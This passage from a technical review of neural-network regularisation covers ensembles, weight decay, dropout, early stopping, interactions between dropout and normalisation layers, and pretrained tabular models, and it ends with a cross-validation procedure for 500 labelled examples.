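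An ensemble of just three networks with 300 million weights each had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single network of unlimited size. Large ensembles worked best when their members were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than would be best for one network alone. Averaging reduces variance, so each member can overfit somewhat more. To avoid running every member for each prediction, the researchers used eight networks to generate extra text and trained one new network on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the eight networks together and 3.57 for the best ordinary network of the same size.

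Gao and colleagues compared dropout with weight decay in their 120-epoch experiment, using a model with 600 million weights. Average accuracy on six sets of test questions was 46.8% with the standard weight decay of 0.1, 50.0% when they raised it to 0.5, and 51.3% with a drop rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The comparison may understate the benefit of weight decay, because results improved up to 0.5, the highest value they tried, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that some models did best with a weight decay of 3.2.

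The placement of dropout also mattered. A drop rate of 0.1 in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stopped validation loss from rising but did not clearly improve performance on the test questions. A flat validation curve therefore does not prove that a regulariser has made the model more useful.

NanoGPT Slowrun, a benchmark from 2026, ranks training methods by the validation loss they reach on the same 100 million training tokens, with no limit on compute. Its baseline uses heavy weight decay, and adding dropout lowered the loss further, so the two complement each other at least in this setting.

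Noise in the input text can also add to strong weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues hid random tokens in a second copy of each text and trained on both copies, using the loss

L(original text) + λ L(text with hidden tokens)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. With 1.4 billion weights, this lowered validation loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and with 72 million by only about 0.006. They estimate that the method is worth about 1.3 times as much text when there are 200 to 400 million tokens. Accuracy rose by ten points on one set of yes-or-no questions, but only from 45% to 55%, and guessing would score 50%.

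*Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) studied BPE dropout, a form of input noise that randomly varies how the tokenizer splits words and, unlike standard dropout, does not switch off any units. BPE dropout helped most when text for pretraining or fine-tuning was scarce. Using it in both stages worked better than using it only for fine-tuning.

### Does repetition decide how much regularisation to use?

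These results suggest that how much regularisation a model needs depends on how many times it trains on the same text, not just on the size of the corpus. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed an early version of this rule, in which the dropout rate is zero in the first epoch and rises with each further one.

The rule correctly predicts whether dropout helps or hurts. Dropout lowered performance in single-pass training of BERT, Pythia and T5, but raised it when T5 trained on the same text 256 times. Ni and colleagues also found that moderate dropout helped a billion-weight model trained 96 times on the same billion tokens. A billion tokens is more than seven times as much text as T5 had in its repeated training, so a model still needs regularisation on a fairly large corpus if training repeats the text often enough.

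The number of repetitions alone does not determine how much a model overfits. Xue and colleagues trained T5 for 256 epochs on each of two corpora. The model overfitted badly on the corpus of 134 million tokens, but its accuracy did not decline on the one of 537 million. Training on the larger corpus also used larger batches, but the result is what one would expect if memorising more text takes more of a network's capacity.

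Repeating text allows a network to memorise it, and how quickly this does harm also depends on the network's size relative to the corpus. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the best settings for 200 million tokens were 16 epochs and a weight decay of 0.8 for a network with 150 million weights (0.75 per token), but 8 epochs and a weight decay of 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion (seven per token).

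Pretraining complicates the rule further. Training Olmo3-7B on the same 400 examples 128 times left its accuracy close to its peak, although the model had millions of weights per example. The paper that found such large gains from weight decay when training from scratch also continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeating the text and combining eight models both improved accuracy, but weight decay did not, possibly because it pulls the weights towards zero and so away from their pretrained values. Early stopping and adapter dropout both keep the model closer to those values.

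## Early stopping and dropout together, and against other methods

Practitioners often use early stopping and dropout in the same training run. Dropout changes the losses that early stopping depends on and how quickly they fall, so settings that suit one method alone may not suit the two together.

### Validation loss below training loss

Dropout raises the reported training loss, so the validation loss can be lower than the training loss. Suppose the average training loss is 0.61 with dropout on and 0.47 with it off, and the validation loss is 0.55. With dropout off, the generalisation gap is 0.08, although the network appears from the reported losses to do better on new examples than on the training set. The gap can be measured by running the training set through the network again with dropout off.

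Noise from the dropout masks does not affect patience, which depends only on the validation loss, but it can affect stopping rules that use training data. Prechelt's PQ criteria measure progress by how much the training error varies over five epochs. The noise keeps the error varying after learning has levelled off, so these criteria would stop training later than intended. The gradient test of Mahsereci and colleagues would tend to stop it earlier, because the masks increase the variance of the gradients and hide the remaining signal.

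### Longer training needs more patience

Training with dropout takes two to three times as long, according to Srivastava and colleagues, so flat stretches in the validation curve are likely to last longer too. If the loss of an ordinary network stays flat for 15 epochs before falling again, a patience of 20 is enough. With dropout, the same stretch might last 30 to 45 epochs, and a patience of 20 would end the run too early. A patience of 40 to 60 is a reasonable starting point.

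A higher learning rate can recover some of the lost time. Srivastava and colleagues suggest 10 to 100 times the best rate for an ordinary network. In software that divides by p during training, the equivalent range at p = 0.5 is 2.5 to 25 times. Steps this large can make the weights grow out of control, so they add a max-norm constraint, which caps the length of each hidden unit's vector of incoming weights, typically at 3 or 4. If an update takes the vector past the cap, the program scales it back to the cap.

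### Can dropout replace early stopping?

Srivastava and colleagues say that dropout prevented overfitting on MNIST even in a network with more than 65 million weights, and that it "does not even need early stopping". The network had about 1,100 weights for each of the 60,000 training images.

Their appendix shows that they still used validation data to decide how long to train. They first held out 10,000 images and adjusted the settings until the lowest validation error came after a million weight updates. Then they returned those images to the training set and retrained from scratch for a million updates. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they had about 600,000 training images and kept the weights with the lowest error on 6,000 validation images.

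Someone with a few hundred examples can't copy the MNIST procedure, because its validation set alone had 10,000. There is also little reason to expect dropout to prevent overfitting in late epochs at that size, since it gave no improvement with 100 or 500 training digits in the same paper. It may still flatten the validation curve enough that stopping at the wrong epoch does less harm. Comparing the final weights with the best checkpoint on the same data would show whether it does.

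### Gene splicing and handwritten digits

The best-known comparison of the two methods on a fairly small dataset is the genetics experiment from the section on averaging, in which networks learned from 2,932 examples to predict gene splicing. The score, code quality, measures how much better the predicted probabilities fit the observed ones than always predicting the average would.

| Method | Code quality in bits (higher is better) |
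|---|---|
| Neural network with early stopping | 440 |
| Regression on a reduced set of inputs | 463 |
| Support vector machine on a reduced set of inputs | 487 |
| Neural network with dropout | 567 |
| Bayesian neural network | 623 |

Srivastava and colleagues measured only the dropout score. The other four come from a 2011 paper by Xiong and colleagues, but both papers used the same five folds. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a max-norm constraint and a high learning rate that fell during training. The table has no result for that network with early stopping in place of dropout, so much of the 127-bit difference between the two ordinary networks may come from the other changes. Still, the early-stopped network did worse than regression. With about three examples per feature, reducing the number of inputs helped more than stopping at the right time.

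The MNIST comparison is better controlled because the network in every row has the same layers and Srivastava and colleagues chose each regulariser's strength using validation data. L2 is another name for weight decay.

| Regulariser | Test error |
|---|---|
| L2 | 1.62% |
| Max-norm | 1.35% |
| Dropout with L2 | 1.25% |
| Dropout with max-norm | 1.05% |

On the 10,000 test images, adding dropout to L2 removed 37 mistakes and adding it to max-norm removed 30. Replacing L2 with max-norm removed 27 mistakes without dropout and 20 with it, so the choice between L2 and max-norm mattered almost as much as adding dropout. The ten-mistake difference between max-norm alone and dropout with L2 is small enough to be chance. None of the rows isolates early stopping, and MNIST's full training set is not small, so the table gives little evidence about which combination would work best with 500 training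 digits.

### Letting a search choose the regularisers

Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, used an automatic search to choose the regularisers for each dataset. They tested a network with nine layers of 512 units on 40 tabular classification datasets of 452 to 416,188 rows. The search could switch 13 regularisers on or off, including dropout, weight decay, batch normalisation, several kinds of data augmentation, and averaging weights or predictions from different points in training. It tried up to 760 combinations per dataset. They then retrained the network with the best combination on the training and validation data together.

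No regulariser was part of the best combination for every dataset. The chosen combination often included at least one method from each broad family, and tuning the combination to the dataset worked better than always using the five most popular methods. Every network trained for 105 epochs, so early stopping was not among the 13 regularisers, and the results don't show how often tuning would select it.

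The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, on the six datasets with at most 1,000 rows. Kadra and colleagues tuned the drop rate separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Rows | No regulariser | Dropout only | Tuned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrhythmia | 452 | 38.0% | 38.7% | 61.5% |
| australian | 690 | 86.3% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| blood | 748 | 67.8% | 68.4% | 67.6% |
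| vehicle | 846 | 83.8% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| anneal | 898 | 84.1% | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| credit-g | 1,000 | 69.4% | 68.1% | 74.6% |

Dropout alone helped on three of these six datasets, hurt on two and made no difference on one. Across all 18 datasets with at most 10,000 rows, it helped on 11 and hurt on 6. On the 22 larger ones, it helped on 19 and hurt on 2. This agrees with the experiments on training set size, in which dropout often did little for the smallest samples.

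The individual small results are unreliable, however. Each comes from a single split that holds out a fifth of the rows for testing, which is about 90 rows for arrhythmia. That dataset's rarest class has two rows, so a single prediction can greatly change the balanced accuracy. The 23-point gain on arrhythmia is probably too large to be luck, but most of the other differences could be.

### Dropout before a normalisation layer

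Batch normalisation is often used with dropout, but it can make dropout harmful. During training, it rescales each unit's values by subtracting their mean over the current batch and dividing by their standard deviation. For predictions, it uses running averages of the means and variances from training. *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed that those averages are wrong if a dropout layer comes before batch normalisation.

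Suppose a unit's values have mean c and variance v, and dropout divides the retained values by p. The variance during training is then

(c² + v)/p − c²

while at prediction time, with dropout off, it is v. For a mean of zero, the ratio of prediction variance to training variance is simply p. At p = 0.5 and v = 1, batch normalisation learns a variance of 2 and divides by 1.41 when it should divide by 1, so the next layer receives values about 30% too small. If the mean is 1 instead of 0, the learned variance is 3 and the values' spread is about 42% too small. The errors can build up over many layers.

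Li and colleagues trained several image networks with dropout at a rate of 0.5 directly before a batch normalisation layer in each block. They then passed the training images through the networks again with dropout off to re-estimate the layers' means and variances without changing any weights. The table gives test error, averaged over five runs.

| Network and dataset | No dropout | Dropout before batch normalisation | After re-estimating |
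|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.02% | 8.42% | 6.42% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.72% | 8.70% | 6.82% |
| PreResNet, CIFAR-100 | 23.73% | 32.45% | 26.57% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 22.58% | 31.45% | 26.98% |

Re-estimating undid about half to two thirds of the damage. The rest must have another cause, such as a drop rate too high for these networks.

The mismatch also interferes with early stopping, because the validation loss is computed in prediction mode. A high or erratic validation loss may therefore reflect wrong variances rather than overfitting. Scoring the training set in prediction mode helps distinguish the two. Li and colleagues found that, with a drop rate of 0.5, two of their networks classified many training images correctly in training mode but misclassified them in prediction mode with the same weights.

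The simplest remedy is to put dropout after the last batch normalisation layer. On CIFAR-10, this raised or lowered the error of the four networks by at most 0.15 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, DenseNet's error fell from 22.58% to 21.86% at a drop rate of 0.1 but rose at 0.5. The conflict is also milder in wide networks with a convolutional layer between the dropout and the normalisation, because summing over many units averages out some of the noise. With dropout in that position, a drop rate of 0.5 lowered Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10 from 3.97% to 3.81%.

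Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, rescales the values within each example and keeps no running averages, but it has a related problem. Ellmen, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models*, proved that if dropout comes directly before layer normalisation, the outputs at prediction time are larger than their training average by a factor of about 1/√p, where p is the probability of keeping a unit. At a drop rate of 0.1, this makes them 5.4% too large, and the researchers measured 5.6% in one model of antibody structure. A correction that needs no retraining improved all ten protein models they tested, by 0.3% to 13%.

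Most transformers add the dropout layer's output to an unmasked signal before normalising. Ellmen and colleagues found the effect too small to matter much in their models when this is done. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) shows that this arrangement still shifts the average inputs to later layers, and that applying dropout after normalisation, just before the next linear layer, avoids the shift.

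### Data augmentation on small image sets

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as flipped or cropped photographs, with their original labels. Unlike dropout, it brings in outside knowledge, because whoever chooses the alterations has to know which ones leave the label correct. *HydraMix* (2025) uses augmentation as the regulariser for networks trained from scratch on a handful of images by mixing features from several of them.

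*Introduction to Computer Vision* compares augmentation with dropout on 80 CIFAR-10 photographs, half of cats and half of trucks. Averaged over three runs, validation accuracy was 78.8% with neither, 80.6% with augmentation and 77.9% with dropout. The textbook describes both methods as modest improvements, but its figures show a slight decline with dropout. Neither difference is reliable with only three runs each. In the same book's example with 12 artificial images, dropout came out seven points ahead, so a gain on one tiny dataset is poor evidence about another.

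In *Regularisation in neural networks*, Opperman and colleagues found that the effect of other methods also depended on the data. In their tests, batch normalisation improved results only on image datasets, and weight penalties did so only on numerical ones.

### Ensembles and pretrained models for tables

Averaging separately trained networks still helps when each of them uses dropout. Srivastava and colleagues report that one dropout network had an error rate of 40.7% on the ImageNet validation images, and that averaging the predictions of five lowered it to 38.1%. Dropout therefore does not provide all the benefit of an ensemble, whether or not dropout itself works by averaging.

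For tabular data, pretrained models such as TabPFN are now the main competition. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports Elo ratings on the 36 smallest datasets in the TabArena benchmark, each with 500 to 10,000 training rows. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. RealMLP is a conventional neural network with carefully chosen defaults, and LightGBM builds boosted decision trees.

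| Method | Elo | Median training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1796 | 2 seconds |
| TabPFN-3 | 1611 | 2 seconds |
| RealMLP, tuned, ensemble | 1455 | 63 minutes |
| RealMLP, tuned | 1382 | 63 minutes |
| LightGBM, tuned, ensemble | 1372 | 15 minutes |
| RealMLP, default settings | 1212 | 16 seconds |

Tuning RealMLP added 170 points, and combining several tuned versions added another 73. TabPFN-3.5 was rated 341 points above that combination, enough to win about seven comparisons in eight. The ratings are for complete methods, so we can't tell from them how much any one regulariser contributed to RealMLP. Prior Labs sells TabPFN, but pretrained models from other developers also did well, including Google's TabFM, rated 1753. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that its own model matched an earlier version of TabPFN on datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples.

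*Beyond IID* (2026), several of whose authors work at Prior Labs, tested 11 methods on 142 datasets. Pretrained models did best on the smallest datasets, which had 100 to 1,000 training rows. They fell behind on very large tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from hospitals, customers or other sources that the training rows don't include. By September, TabPFN-3.5 had matched the best conventional methods on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows.

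A large lead in Elo can correspond to a small gain on any one dataset, because the rating depends on how often a method wins and not on the size of each win. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, another tree method, on several medical tables. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 to XGBoost's 0.828 on diabetes, 0.901 to 0.885 on heart disease, and 0.995 to 0.988 on breast cancer. Each difference is smaller than the spread reported for XGBoost's score. On MIMIC and eICU, two collections of intensive-care records, XGBoost was ahead by about 0.03.

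A pretrained model is the first thing to try for an ordinary table with a few hundred rows, and it needs neither early stopping nor dropout. Training a network from scratch makes more sense when the data are not tabular, no suitable pretrained model exists, or the network must have a particular structure.

### A procedure for 500 labelled examples

The following procedure tests whether early stopping and dropout each improve a small classifier. It compares four versions of the network.

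| | Last weights | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | A | B |
| Tuned drop rate | C | D |

1. Divide the 500 examples into five outer folds of 100 with similar class proportions. Keep examples from the same patient or other source in the same fold. Set one fold aside for testing, which leaves 400 examples.
2. Divide the 400 into five inner folds, and do this five times with different shuffles. This gives 25 pairs of 320 training and 80 validation examples. *Beyond IID* found that this repeated division led to better test results than a single division into eight folds when there were fewer than 500 training rows.
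3. For each pair, train one network at each of four drop rates for the hidden units: 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Don't drop inputs, and place dropout after any batch normalisation. Use different starting weights for each pair, but the same ones for all four drop rates.
4. Train for 300 epochs without dropout and 900 with it. Save the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and record the loss at the last epoch.
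5. For D, choose the drop rate with the lowest average loss at the best checkpoint. For C, choose the rate with the lowest average loss at the last epoch, which may be higher because dropout then has to control overfitting alone. Zero is a candidate in both cases.
6. For A and C, train 25 new networks each on all 400 examples and keep the last weights. These versions need no validation set, so they should have the benefit of the extra data.
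7. For each version, average the predictions of its 25 networks on the 100 test examples.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for the other outer folds, then repeat the whole procedure with new shuffles and new starting weights.

This means training 1,500 networks, which takes a little over four hours at ten seconds each. The best learning rate may differ between drop rates, so trying two or three learning rates at each drop rate is worthwhile if time allows.

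Testing a patience setting needs no extra training runs. The saved validation curves show where a patience of 30 epochs without dropout, or 90 with it, would have stopped each run. If the lowest validation loss before that point is nearly always the lowest of the whole run, later experiments can use that patience to save time. Otherwise, the patience is too short.

Whether each method is worth keeping depends on what it adds to the other. The difference between D and B measures what dropout adds to early stopping, and the difference between D and C measures what early stopping adds to dropout. Comparing B and C only with A could credit both methods with the same improvement.

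If, in one pass through the 500 examples, D alone is right on 25 and B alone is right on 15, then D is 2 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of √(25 + 15)/500, or about 1.3 points. This is weak evidence for dropout. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the outer folds share training data. Repeating the procedure with new starting weights reduces the uncertainty due to random variation in training, but reducing the uncertainty due to the small dataset requires more labelled examples. Cross-entropy may reveal a difference that accuracy misses.

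If the results for D and B are too close to tell apart, B is the better choice because it trains in a third of the time. If the results for D and C are too close, C is simpler because it needs no validation set once the user has fixed the drop rate and the number of epochs.

The comparison should also include a simple baseline, such as logistic regression with weight decay, and a pretrained model if one suits the data, all tested on the same outer folds. For images, it should include augmentation with and without dropout. If D beats A, B and C but loses to the pretrained model, the user doesn't need D's network, even though both regularisers improved it.

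To build the final classifier, the user applies the chosen version's steps to all 500 examples and averages the resulting 25 networks. That version's outer-fold score estimates its accuracy, but the estimate will be slightly too high if the user chose the version by comparing those scores.
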